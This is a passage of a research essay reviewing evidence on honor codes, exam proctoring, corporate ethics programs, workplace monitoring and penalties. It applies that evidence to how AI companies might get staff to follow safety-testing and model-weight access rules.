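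The wording may not matter much either. Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theory-Informed Message Framing Drive Honest and Motivated Performance*, wrote 45 short messages based on 15 psychological ideas, including social norms, self-image and confidence, and tested them on 1,232 people solving anagrams online for money. The share who cheated on every item fell from 33% to 19%, and the share who never cheated rose from 53% to 63%, which implies that the share who cheated on some but not all items rose from 14% to 18%. Messages about what other people do worked no better than messages about believing in yourself. The comparison group read nothing, so any short text that made people pause might have had the same effect.

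### When the message comes, and whether anyone acts on it

Timing probably matters more than wording. Inside Higher Ed describes a trial in which Frank LoSchiavo and Mark Shatz divided an online course into two groups of 42 and had one group sign an honor code in the first week, before any assignments. By the end of the term, both groups admitted to about the same amount of cheating. At a university without an honor code, Konheim-Kalkstein and colleagues (2008) compared classes that used one with ordinary classes and also found no difference in reported cheating, according to Fendler and colleagues. Both studies relied on students' own accounts and could have missed a modest effect. Still, all the positive results above come from messages that people read just before they had the chance to cheat.

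A threat also has to be believable. *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, by Dench and Joyce, reports a randomized trial in which warning students that instructors could detect plagiarism had little effect. But telling students that the instructors had caught them and put them on a watch list cut later attempts by at least 65%.

According to Georgia Tech's account of the trial, cheating in the finance and management courses fell by 80% to 90% in the following semesters, even before the instructors began policing those classes. Dench took this as a sign that the culture around cheating had changed. But students could equally have heard from friends that instructors in these courses catch cheaters. The software also could not detect answers copied from outside the class, so some students may have switched to copying from those sources.

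These results fit a review of 63 honesty experiments, cited by Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, which found that some people cheat whatever happens, some never do, and the rest respond to monitoring and to how bad lying makes them feel. Reminders and warnings work on that last group, whose size must vary a good deal between an online job site and a company.

### Stanford and Princeton bring back proctors

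While researchers were testing pledges and reminders on exam papers, two of the best-known honor-code universities were losing confidence in unsupervised exams. Stanford had long barred instructors from proctoring and expected students to report one another. In 2023 the mathematician Richard Taylor proposed allowing proctoring. Under his motion, instructors would have a right to "reasonable proctoring" but would have to avoid "unusual and unreasonable precautions" (Stanford, 2023).

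Stanford began a multi-year pilot the next year, and on April 23, 2026 its Faculty Senate voted unanimously to permit proctoring. Both student legislatures had already agreed. In Stanford's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026), Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, a chemistry lecturer who co-chaired the working group behind the proposal, said the old rules placed "an unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to choose between cheating to keep up and reporting their peers. The working group cited instructors' reports that proctoring had clarified standards and reduced frustration, and comments from students who thought it fairer. These reports and comments are evidence about whether people like proctoring, but they reveal little about how much cheating it prevents. Since September 1, 2026, instructors may proctor but do not have to.

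Princeton went further on May 11, 2026, when its faculty, with one vote against, made proctoring compulsory for in-class exams for the first time since the university introduced its honor code in 1893. The rule took effect on July 1. McCabe had lived under the honor code as a student, and his classmates remembered it as almost never broken.

AI played a larger part in Princeton's decision than in Stanford's. Bonette (2026), in *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*, reports that Michael Gordin, the dean who prepared the proposal, reasoned that generative AI made cheating easier and, because students could use it on a small device, harder for classmates to notice and report. Princeton professor Kim Lane Scheppele called AI "the breaking point" in a comment quoted by AACRAO, an association of university registrars, and said students felt they could no longer enforce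 the code.

Students had also become less willing to report cheating. University leaders blamed fear of doxing, the publication of someone's personal details online, according to WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*. In a 2025 survey, 44.6% of seniors knew of violations they had not reported, according to a summary of the student newspaper's coverage on daily.dev. About 30% of seniors admitted to cheating, according to Shibu's *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years* (2026).

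These figures show that the code was working badly, but showing that AI had made it worse would take comparable figures from earlier years. Gordin's proposal referred only to a "perception" that cheating had become widespread. The mechanism is plausible, though, and the earlier example of the engineer with five colleagues shows how much it could matter. If new tools halve each colleague's chance of seeing the shortcut and fear halves the willingness to report it, the chance of detection drops from 14% to under 4%, and taking the shortcut is again in the engineer's interest. An engineer who hands an evaluation to an AI agent likewise does less of the work where colleagues can see it, although the agent's logs may make up for that if someone reads them.

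Princeton has kept much of the old system. Students remain bound by the code, and the student-run Honor Committee still hears cases. Proctors act as witnesses, do not interfere during the exam, and report any suspected cheating to the committee.

### The reply from defenders

Several Princeton alumni objected in letters published with Bonette's article. James Wright, class of 1958, remembered feeling "a tiny surge of pride" whenever he signed the pledge, and expected both the pride and the trust to shrink. Randy Evans, class of 1969, thought that proctoring tells students the university expects them to cheat. No one has yet shown that this crowding-out argument holds at Princeton. In a survey of 806 students there, 50.1% favored proctored exams and 44.9% opposed them. Some supporters may be honest students who were tired of competing with cheats.

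Peter Turchi, class of 1967, said that students had always proctored one another and that the system worked as long as they reported what they saw.

The obvious reply is that they had stopped doing so. Evans and Turchi also argued that universities could redesign exams so that AI doesn't help, or openly allow its use. Evans suggested that students leave their phones at the door. Critics quoted in The College Fix's *Princeton ditches 133-year Honor Code, adds exam proctors over AI cheating fears* wanted clearer rules and lessons in responsible AI use instead of proctors.

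The experiments give the defenders some support. In the Chinese study of supervised exams, 68% of students who had no reminder cheated with a proctor in the room, and Fendler and colleagues found copying in both of their supervised rooms. A proctor who only watches may not prevent much cheating. Collecting phones removes the opportunity without accusing anyone in particular, as do limits on access to model weights. But it does not help with take-home work, and most of an engineer's work is more like take-home work than an exam.

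### What an AI company could expect from a pledge

Many companies ask staff to attest once a year that they have read a policy and follow it, often by clicking a box at the end of an online course. On this evidence, such an attestation probably changes behavior very little. Staff make the promise on a screen, months before they are tempted to break it, much as LoSchiavo and Shatz's students signed their honor code in the first week. The attestation still makes a later penalty fairer, because an employee who has signed cannot easily plead ignorance.

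More training would not obviously help. *The quizzical failure of a nudge on academic integrity education* (2023) describes a randomized trial in which a short quiz failed to interest students in an online integrity course.

A prompt at the moment of action looks more promising. The form on which an engineer files an evaluation could include the rule on test settings, the consequences of misreporting them, and a question about which steps the team skipped. That question would also catch slips, which a pledge cannot. The form should make the honest answer easy to give, since the workers who had typed a promise were less likely to admit breaking it. Asking staff to swear they followed every step may therefore make them less likely to report the ones they skipped.

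The participants in these experiments were students and online workers who mostly saw the message once. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues warn that people may grow numb to a warning they see repeatedly. An engineer might file dozens of evaluations a year and see the same message each time.

One person's shortcut also matters more in safety testing than in an exam. Suppose that 20 people each carry out one essential step before a release, and each has a 10% chance of cutting a corner. The chance that at least one does is 88%. If a reminder halves each person's chance, as the better results above suggest it might, the chance is still 64%. A university would be very pleased with that reminder, but the company would still end up with a flawed evaluation more often than not, so it would have to check the steps that matter most.

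## Company ethics programs: values, codes and their enforcement

Most large American companies have an ethics program that resembles a college honor code, with a written code of conduct, training and a hotline. They have a financial reason to, because under guidelines the US Sentencing Commission published in 1991, a convicted company receives a lighter penalty if it had an effective program for preventing and detecting violations. Many regulators came to suspect that these programs existed only on paper, and in 2004 the commission told companies to promote an ethical culture as well. According to Treviño, Haidt and Filabi's *Regulating for ethical culture* (2017), this left companies and regulators unsure how to create or assess such a culture.

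California's Senate Bill 53 puts large AI developers in a similar position, because a company can publish the safety framework the law requires without its engineers reading it.

### Rules or shared aims

In a compliance-based program, a company tells staff the rules, looks for breaches and punishes them. In a values-based program, it tries to get staff to share the aims behind the rules, mainly through leaders who follow the rules themselves and discuss hard cases openly. For a safety test, a company with a compliance-based program might tell an engineer to use the strongest settings because it audits the logs. A company with a values-based program might explain that a weak test could let a dangerous model out, and ask the engineer to speak up if the prescribed settings look too weak.

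The corporate lawyer Scott Killingsworth argues in *Modeling the Message* (2012) that a values-based program helps most in situations that no policy covers, because staff can still follow their values. Staff who have learned to look outside themselves for guidance may be swayed by a large bonus or a persuasive colleague. He also thinks that heavy talk of monitoring and punishment encourages staff to treat a breach as a gamble they might win.

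He opens with the Ten Commandments experiment as evidence, but 25 laboratories later failed to reproduce it. His point about unforeseen situations doesn't depend on that experiment, and it matters at a company whose models keep gaining abilities that nobody has written rules for.

*Encouraging ethics in organizations* argues that a company can combine the two kinds of program "up to a point", since one that takes a value seriously may have to dismiss people who flagrantly violate it.

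### What staff think the program is for

Linda Treviño, who had surveyed colleges with McCabe, used the same method to study companies. For *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, Treviño, Weaver and colleagues (1999) sent a questionnaire to more than 10,000 randomly chosen employees of six large American companies in different industries. *Are you thinking of instituting an ethics/compliance program?*, a short article in the trade magazine Workforce that appears to describe the same survey, reports that just over 2,800 people responded, or roughly a quarter. It attributes the work to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed three years later after the Enron scandal.

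The researchers asked staff what they thought their company's ethics program was designed to do, and sorted the answers into four types. They then related each type to seven outcomes. One was how often staff had seen any of 32 kinds of misconduct in the past year, such as lying to customers or falsifying financial reports. The others were whether staff noticed ethical issues, asked for advice, gave managers bad news, would report a colleague's violation, made better decisions because of the program and felt committed to the company.

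| What staff thought the program was for | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Encouraging shared values | Best on all seven |
| Preventing, detecting and punishing violations | Good, but weaker |
| Keeping good relations with customers, suppliers and the community | Good, but weaker |
| Shielding top management from blame | Staff saw more misconduct, noticed fewer ethical issues and asked for less advice |

Workforce reports that a program of the last type can lead to more misconduct than having no program at all. The survey could not have tested that directly, because all six companies had programs. Even the milder finding is worrying for an AI company. An engineer could easily conclude that a safety framework exists to satisfy California law and to give executives a defense after an accident. That engineer would probably treat a safety test as a formality, as Duke's students seem to have treated their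 lab reports.

The ranking compares employees' beliefs about programs, not the programs themselves. Two people at the same company could take the same training and classify it differently. Someone who likes the company will tend to credit it with good motives and recall little misconduct, while someone with a grudge will tend to do the reverse. When the supposed cause and the supposed effect are measured in the same questionnaire, general contentment can produce a correlation between them by itself. The survey is therefore good evidence that misconduct is correlated with cynicism about management, but much weaker evidence that a company would reduce misconduct by rewriting its program in the language of values.

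The researchers also asked about nine features of what this literature calls ethical culture (similar to an integrity climate), including fair treatment, leaders' commitment to ethics, open discussion, and whether the company rewards ethical behavior and punishes unethical behavior. Killingsworth reports that all nine were associated with better results on all seven outcomes, and that together they mattered more than the type of program. Because punishment is one of the nine, the survey is less clear evidence for values over discipline than the ranking suggests. In their 2017 review, Treviño and colleagues conclude that a mainly values-based program can work very well if the company backs it with accountability and discipline.

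*Compliance and values oriented ethics programs*, a separate survey at one large financial company, had a similar result. Staff who thought the program was about values did better on seven outcomes, and those who thought it was about compliance did better on four. This survey has the same weakness as the larger one.

### Legitimacy against penalties

In *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (2005), Tom Tyler, a psychologist known for his work on why people obey the law, names two motives that could make employees follow rules without supervision. They are legitimacy and value congruence. Value congruence is an employee's belief that the company's values match their own.

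He and Steven Blader then tested these motives against penalties in two studies, which they summarize in an article for NYU Stern. The first covered 540 employees of one division of a multinational bank, who had worked there for 13 years on average. The employees rated how often they followed the rules, how often they did so when nobody would know, and how often they ignored them. Legitimacy and value congruence predicted their answers better than the expected chance of detection and the expected penalty.

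The second study covered employees of many companies across the United States. Legitimacy and value congruence again predicted all three kinds of behavior, but this time so did the expected chance of detection. Penalties and detection together predicted ordinary compliance better than the two ethical motives did. The ethical motives remained better predictors of whether employees followed rules when unobserved and avoided deliberate breaches.

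A plausible reason detection mattered only in the second study is that everyone in the first worked in the same division, presumably under much the same monitoring, so monitoring could explain little of the difference between them. Employees of different companies face very different monitoring. Tyler's estimate that incentives at work account for about 10% of the variation in employees' behavior is easy to misread for the same reason. If everyone at an AI company believes that stealing model weights leads to prison, that belief may prevent every theft while explaining none of the variation among employees. Killingsworth makes a bigger mistake when he writes that internal motives drove over 80% of compliance choices and that fear and reward drove less than 20%. Those figures are probably shares of statistical variation, not shares of choices.

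Some of the questions also favored legitimacy over penalties as a predictor of rule-following. Penalties could hardly predict whether people follow rules when nobody will know, because there is no chance of being caught. And one statement that measured legitimacy was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified", while one question about rule-breaking asked how often people neglected their supervisor's instructions, which is close to asking the same thing twice.

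Blader and Tyler anticipated part of the problem and, in the second study, also had supervisors rate many employees. From these results, they conclude that the ethical motives generally have the stronger influence. The supervisors' ratings are a useful check on boasting, but they cannot capture what people do when nobody is watching, which is where legitimacy should matter most.

The statement about supervisors raises a harder problem for AI companies, because an engineer who believes that disobeying the boss is seldom justified will also skip a test when the boss says to. A safety policy needs staff who regard it as legitimate and will follow it even when their own manager tells them not to. Tyler and Blader's measure does not distinguish these people from those who are merely obedient.

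Penalties may matter more when breaking a rule doesn't offend people's morals. Killingsworth describes a study by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel of people's willingness to report illegal conduct. Many would report a morally offensive violation whatever the incentive, but incentives made a substantial difference for other violations. Faking a test for biological weapons risk would probably outrage most researchers, while leaving a contractor's access open for an extra month would not. A company that relies on values to prevent faked tests may still need audits and penalties for rules like those on contractor access.

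### A code on the website and a code in force

In 2010, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño pooled more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. They found that having a code of conduct made no detectable difference, but staff made fewer unethical choices where they thought the company enforced its code. If shared values were enough, a code that expressed them well should help by itself.

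When a company disciplines a star researcher for skipping an evaluation, staff learn both that breaches have consequences and that the company meant what it wrote. A correlation between enforcement and good behavior cannot separate these two effects, and it does not by itself justify more surveillance. Killingsworth cites a 2007 study by the Corporate Executive Board, a research firm, in which differences in companies' controls made little difference to how much misconduct staff saw. Fear of retaliation was the strongest predictor of how much they saw. Controls that nobody acts on are probably about as ineffective as a code that nobody enforces.

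Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, avoided the problem of the single questionnaire by taking their outcomes from a separate source. They first read the websites of the S&P 500 companies. About 85% had a section on corporate culture, and 70% of companies advertised integrity and respect. The advertised values had no significant correlation with the companies' performance. An early draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), also found that advertised values were uncorrelated with the values that employees, and even managers, held.

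They then turned to surveys of employees at more than 1,000 American firms, which included two questions about the integrity of management. These answers did correlate with performance. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher on integrity were 0.19 standard deviations higher on Tobin's Q, a measure of how highly investors value a firm relative to its assets, and 0.09 higher on profitability. Because contented staff might rate everything highly, the economists adjusted for replies to statements that have little to do with integrity, such as "This is a physically safe place to work", and the correlation remained.

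This is the best-designed of the company studies, but its outcomes are financial. Profits also make it easier for a firm to keep its promises, which may explain some of the effect. The contrast between the two measures applies most directly to AI companies. A frontier safety policy on a website is an advertised value, and by itself it gives outsiders little reason to expect that staff will follow it.

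Perceived integrity was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at publicly traded firms than at similar private ones. The published version (2015) keeps this conclusion. One explanation the economists offer is that a harsh public response to a breach deters other staff but may lead investors to suspect that there is more to find, so the chief executive of a listed company is tempted to soften it. Similarly, an AI company that dismisses someone for falsifying an evaluation reveals the falsification, but if it settles the matter quietly, staff don't learn that the rule is enforced.

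Companies rarely know which parts of their programs work. In *Cultures of Compliance*, the law professor Langevoort writes that common practices seem to spread more through pressure to conform than through hard evidence. He quotes a compliance officer on whether their own program is effective: "We haven't figured that out yet."

### When leaders relax the policy

A values-based program asks staff to judge conduct by the company's values, and staff can judge their leaders the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its original commitment to pause with a weaker one. What follows is extrapolation, because none of the researchers above surveyed the same employees before and after their leaders loosened such a rule, and Tyler expressly excludes companies whose leaders break rules for their own profit.

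Blader and Tyler expect that leaders who ignore their own code will lose legitimacy, and that staff will stop seeing the company's values as their own. The Ethics Resource Center (ERC) lists things that employees watch for, including whether leaders uphold standards when doing so reduces revenue and whether people who bend the rules get promoted. Guiso and colleagues argue that when managers keep their word, doing so becomes a norm that colleagues can enforce by shunning anyone who breaks it, and that a breach at the top can cause the norm to collapse. On this account, a values-based program is more fragile than one based on threats, because a company that had only ever threatened its staff could change a rule and expect the same grudging obedience.

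But legitimacy and value congruence don't always occur together. Suppose one engineer tests carefully because she thinks a careless release could kill people, and another because he trusts the company's judgment. If leaders weaken the policy, she loses trust in them but still has her reason for testing, while he probably accepts the weaker policy as the new standard. She may, however, stop raising concerns that she expects leaders to ignore, or leave, and the company would then lose someone who never needed checking.

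How staff respond to a rule change depends largely on why they think leaders made it. Employees who accept Anthropic's argument about the danger of pausing alone can see the new rule as faithful to the old aim. Those who think the argument is a commercial excuse may come to see the whole policy as a shield for management, the bottom row of Treviño's table. Tyler found that fair procedures did the most to make employees see rules as legitimate, which suggests that leaders should hear objections and explain a change before they announce it. Visible sacrifice should also help. OpenAI's pause in training the Astra models in August 2026 was the kind of sacrifice the ERC describes, at least for staff who did not think the framework required a full halt.

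The new rule's wording also matters. Guiso and colleagues argue that a norm has to be coarse so that colleagues can easily see when someone violates it. Any engineer can tell whether a company paused when its safeguards were not ready, but hardly anyone can tell whether its leaders "strongly considered" pausing. The flexible rule may be wiser, but it gives staff less to hold their leaders to and less to cite when holding one another to the rest of the policy.

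One experiment varied what leaders said, though only in a role-play. In a 2010 study by Scott Reynolds and colleagues, described by Killingsworth, business students read a memo from an imaginary chief executive and later filed an insurance claim. Some memos praised a culture of doing "what it takes" to be competitive, and others praised a culture of doing what is right. Killingsworth reports that students who believed business is inherently moral and read the "what it takes" memo were 33 times more likely than the average participant to inflate the claim. That figure cannot be a simple ratio of cheating rates unless the group was tiny, because a group that makes up a quarter of the participants can cheat at no more than four times the average rate. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The result also suggests that the people most at risk are those who assume their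 company is on the side of good, and AI safety teams probably have many of them.

A company could learn more about its own case by asking staff, before and after each amendment, what they think the policy is for and how often they have seen someone skip a step. Treviño and colleagues advise having a trusted outside body run such surveys without ever identifying individuals. They also warn that top managers usually view the culture more favorably than their staff do, so the answers should be separated by rank. They point to Britain's Banking Standards Board, which had 31 member companies in 2017, as a model for an industry body. A similar body for AI developers could compare staff across companies, although small evaluation teams would make it hard to keep the answers anonymous.

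## Monitoring and penalties in field experiments

Surveys of staff cannot show whether checks make people behave better or whether well-run companies check more. A better test is to measure what staff do before and after a workplace starts or stops monitoring on a known date. Several researchers have found or arranged such cases. Their results also bear on the hypothetical engineer whose conscience weakened once the company began to check, so that weak enforcement did more harm than none.

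### Restaurant thefts and invented pledges

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied software that detects theft by waiters in 392 restaurants belonging to five American chains. In one trick, known as the wagon wheel, a waiter uses the till system to move an iced tea that one customer has paid for onto the bill of a new customer who ordered the same thing, then keeps the second payment. Every week, the software sent each restaurant's manager a report naming the waiters behind the most blatant cases.

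The vendor's crew installed the software on its own schedule and did not start with the restaurants that had the most theft, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had the software with similar ones still waiting for it. The vendor also ran the software on old sales records, which revealed earlier thefts that the managers had never seen.

Detected theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The sum is small because the software flagged only cases that a waiter could not explain away, and managers believed their real losses were much larger. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, although some restaurants had no third month in the data. Revenue rose by about 7%, or almost $3,000 a week. Waiters depend largely on tips, so those who could no longer steal had a reason to sell more drinks. Some of the extra revenue may also be money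 that waiters had previously stolen without being detected. Engineers don't earn tips, so they lack this incentive to produce more, and an AI company should expect work to take longer when they stop cutting corners.

Managers achieved this without firing many people. Most were reluctant to fire waiters because training new ones is expensive and they would have had to replace a large share of their staff. They also worried that accusations would cause resentment, so most seem to have just told staff about the software. Nearly all of the improvement came from waiters who stayed and changed their behavior. Waiters with a record of theft became more likely to leave, but not in the two weeks after a report named them, so they probably left by choice.

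The installation also gave managers a weekly ranking of waiters by productivity, which could have raised sales on its own. Bartenders, whom the vendor did not rank, sold more too, though the fall in their theft was less certain. Nobody could check whether waiters switched to kinds of theft that the software missed, such as taking food home.

Pierce and colleagues note that an earlier study had a true experimental design, which theirs lacked. Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002) worked with a company whose call-center staff phoned people to ask for donations and earned more if they brought in more pledges. The company checked for invented pledges by calling some of the supposed donors back, and the researchers varied how many it called. When checks became rarer, a sizeable group of employees invented more pledges, as the deterrence calculation predicts, but many others did not change at all.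 Those who took advantage tended to think that the employer was unfair and uncaring. This fits Tyler's finding that legitimacy predicts how people behave unobserved, and here the researchers measured dishonesty by counting false claims instead of relying on self-reports.

The company can also reduce the temptation to misbehave. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* (Flory, Leibbrandt and List, 2016) reports another call-center experiment, in which paying staff according to how they ranked against one another raised output but also led to cheating and sabotage of colleagues. An unexpected bonus removed much of the bad behavior. An AI company that ties bonuses to launch dates similarly raises the gain from taking shortcuts, so it needs more checks to offset it.

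### Hand-washing in hospitals

Hospital hand-washing resembles safety testing more than theft does. Hardly any nurse disputes the rule, but it is tedious, a single lapse usually has no visible effect, and a nurse may have to follow it 100 times in a 12-hour shift. Fewer than half of caregivers follow it consistently. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* describes a study of more than 4,000 caregivers, who cleaned their hands on 43% of the required occasions at the start of a long shift and 35% at the end.

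A second study, *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015), followed 71 units in 42 hospitals for up to three and a half years. Staff wore radio badges that recorded whenever they used a sanitizer dispenser. According to UCLA Anderson Review, dispenser use rose from 28.4 times per bed per day just before tracking began to 46 at its launch, while use by workers without badges did not change. Use kept rising until the 20th month, then declined, and by the end of the third year it was back at its first-month level. The researchers calculated that, at that rate of decline, the gain would take ten years to disappear.

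Nine units stopped tracking individuals but kept counting dispenser use, which fell to 28.4 uses per bed per day, compared with 35 before the tracking began. The review also gives 28.4 as the average for all units at the start, so one of the two figures may be an error. But Staats and colleagues report that compliance in the nine units ended up below its original level.

The researchers suspect that years of wearing a badge had crowded out some of the staff's own motivation to wash their hands. That is plausible but not proved. The researchers did not choose the nine units at random, and some may have dropped the badges because their managers had already lost interest. Staff may also have concluded from the badges' removal that hand-washing no longer mattered to anyone in charge. Under any of these explanations, a company that starts monitoring and later abandons it may end up worse off than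 if it had never started.

Monitoring helped most in units where more staff already washed their hands. The researchers' 2015 summary describes these units as having stronger social norms. They seem to have inferred the norms from earlier compliance, which could equally reflect better managers or a lighter workload. Still, if monitoring mainly replaced conscience, the largest gains should have come in the units with the lowest earlier compliance.

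### Fines for late parents

The best-known evidence that penalties can backfire comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m. In week 5, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine in week 17 without explanation. The averages below come from the paper's counts for each center.

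| Late pick-ups per center per week | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Weak detection cannot have been the cause, since a teacher had to wait with the child and parents knew she would notice.

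The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher late and stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for it. The fine was also a fair price, about what a baby-sitter would have cost, since baby-sitters in Haifa earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest an explanation that does not involve guilt. The parents' contract did not specify what would happen if they came late, and some may have feared that the center would eventually expel their child. They learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to expect. That belief would have outlasted the fine, which would explain why lateness did not fall once the fine ended. This explanation is more troubling for a company that vaguely threatens "appropriate and proportional" action. If it publishes a scale of penalties that starts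 with a mild reprimand, some staff will discover that they had been more afraid than they needed to be.

A French town got the opposite result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which in 2013 began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centers. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. Parents had helped design the scheme in a working group, and the town justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff, with little emphasis on money. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and as a last resort the town could exclude the child.

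Deschamps and Pénin had no comparison group, so lateness might have fallen anyway, and they cannot tell which feature of the scheme mattered. But the town had a stronger norm of punctuality than the Haifa centers, with parents late for about 0.6% of pick-ups compared with roughly 5% in Haifa, and the fine did not destroy that norm.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, turned the Haifa study into a survey that asked online workers to imagine being the parents. Respondents expected to be late less often with a fine, showed little sign of losing their social motives, and returned to their earlier answers when the fine ended. The Haifa parents' actual behavior is better evidence, because people asked to imagine a fine may just give the common-sense answer. Still, the survey weakens the claim that fines generally make people treat a duty as something they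 can pay to avoid.

### Certainty and severity

In the deterrence calculation, a larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection. Pierce and colleagues note that firms seldom combine rare checks with severe penalties, even though checks are expensive and threatening a penalty costs little.

Dismissal is the harshest penalty an employer can impose, and managers hesitate to use it, as the restaurant managers did when it would have meant firing much of their staff. Raising the severity of a penalty can therefore make punishment less likely. People who feel sure that nobody will notice also have little reason to think about the penalty. Theft fell in the restaurants after they raised the chance of detection and left the penalty roughly as it was.

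Some evidence from environmental regulation supports enforcement. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine for water pollution cut statewide violations by about two-thirds in the following year, with other plants responding almost as strongly as the fined plant. An additional fine had a much larger effect than an additional inspection, and non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

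The fine also changed what plant managers believed about their regulator, so its effect can't be credited to severity alone. An inspection makes it more likely that somebody notices a violation. A fine shows everyone that the regulator acts on the violations it notices, which makes punishment seem more certain as well. Compliance probably depends on the certainty of a consequence that people care about. The Haifa parents were certain to be detected, but most could easily afford the penalty. *Information and Credible Sanctions* described students in a similar position, who ignored news of plagiarism software until their instructors put the cheaters on a watch list.

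Raising the chance of a penalty therefore has more effect when the penalty is large, and vice versa. For example, increasing the chance of a $3 fine from 50% to 100% adds only $1.50 to the expected cost of coming late. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of pollution enforcement, models this by letting the effect of each factor depend on the level of the other.

### When crowding out appears

Small penalties carry the clearest risk of reducing cooperation. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, ran experiments in which people chose whether to cooperate when doing so would leave them somewhat worse off. People cooperated less under a weak system of checks and penalties than under no system at all. The second study suggests this happened because people saw the choice as a business decision, not an ethical one, when sanctions were in place.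 People who see it that way will cooperate only if the penalty is strong.

How much people trust their employer matters too. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored employees were more likely to ignore instructions, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose. Employers may have been monitoring staff they already distrusted, so the researchers gave another 200 employees tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more.

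Thiel and colleagues conclude that people who know someone is watching feel less responsible for their own conduct, as though that responsibility had passed to the watcher. The effect was weaker among employees who thought their employer treated them fairly. Similarly, in Nagin's call-center study, the workers who exploited a gap in the checks were those who resented the company.

But Deschamps and Pénin cite laboratory work by Mulder and colleagues (2006) in which introducing sanctions reduced cooperation among players who had trusted one another a great deal. The two results concern different kinds of trust. Employees who distrust management tend to see a new check as hostile, while colleagues who trust one another may take it as a sign that some of them are cheating and become less willing to stay honest themselves. A close-knit safety team whose members suspect the executives would be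 at risk of both reactions.

The last condition is that staff read the check as an accusation. Whether they do probably depends largely on the reasons they hear for the check and on what it records. The restaurant software and the hospital badges recorded the specific act that managers wanted to change. Many tools that companies now buy, such as keystroke tracking and video surveillance, record almost everything else, and an employee could fairly conclude that the company suspects them of something it can't name. This difference may be why the field studies found better behavior under monitoring while Thiel and colleagues found worse.

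### Logging access to model weights

Suppose an AI company requires that every use of its model weights go through a system that records who opened them, when, and for what purpose. The log could in principle make detection almost certain, but only if someone reads it. Reading it well is hard because breaches are rare, so even a fairly accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose staff open the weights 1,000 times a week and five of those uses break the rules. An alarm that catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 2% of the other uses would produce four true alarms and about 20 false ones.

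The restaurant vendor avoided this by flagging only cases that nobody could defend. If the company's alarm caught 40% of breaches and wrongly flagged only one proper use in 1,000, two of its three weekly alarms would be real breaches. A 40% chance of detection is well above the 10% at which the hypothetical engineer's shortcut stopped being worthwhile. An employee who broke the rule once a week would have an 87% chance of triggering at least one alarm within a month. Someone who copies the weights once and leaves would have a 60% chance of escaping detection, so the company needs controls on copying to prevent that.

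After every true alarm, someone should ask the employee about it within days. Most breaches will turn out to be slips or haste, and for those a conversation is enough. Employees who repeatedly breach the policy should lose their access, and those who copy deliberately should lose their jobs. A small automatic charge would be the worst choice, because a team with a launch on Friday would gladly give up a little of its computing budget for each unlogged use.

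Researchers are more likely to accept the log if they help write the rule, as the parents in Asnières did, and if the company explains that the log is meant to guard against theft. The company would lose that acceptance if it also used the records to see who works late. The log should also cover executives, since staff will notice if it doesn't.

The hospital results suggest that the company should budget for the log's third year as well as its first. Staff will get used to the log, and its reviewers will get bored. If the company later switches it off to save money, staff may become more careless with the weights than they were before it existed. While the log is running, they may also find ways around it, such as using a colleague's open session, which the log would record under the colleague's name. The company can catch some, but not all, of these workarounds by comparing the log with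 other records.

This kind of monitoring suits access to model weights. Few engineers feel strongly about typing in a reason before opening a file, so the log has little moral motivation to crowd out. In safety testing, however, a log can show that an engineer ran a test and at which settings, but it reveals little about how hard the engineer tried to find out what the model could do. That effort depends mostly on the engineer caring about the answer. A company that judged its testers by their logs might get complete records but less thorough tests.

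## Why employees break computer security rules

Many of the rules in a frontier safety policy are ordinary computer security rules, such as using your own login, waiting for a second approval and not copying files elsewhere. Other companies have had such rules for decades, and for about twenty years researchers have asked employees why they break them. Most of this research relies on questionnaires. The main exception is work on phishing, the fraudulent emails that trick people into handing over passwords. Several employers have sent their own staff fake phishing emails and counted who fell for them.

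### What predicts compliance

In *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot (2019) pooled 95 papers on compliance with security policies. They sorted the 401 factors those papers tested into 17 categories and concluded that much of the field had chosen its theories badly.

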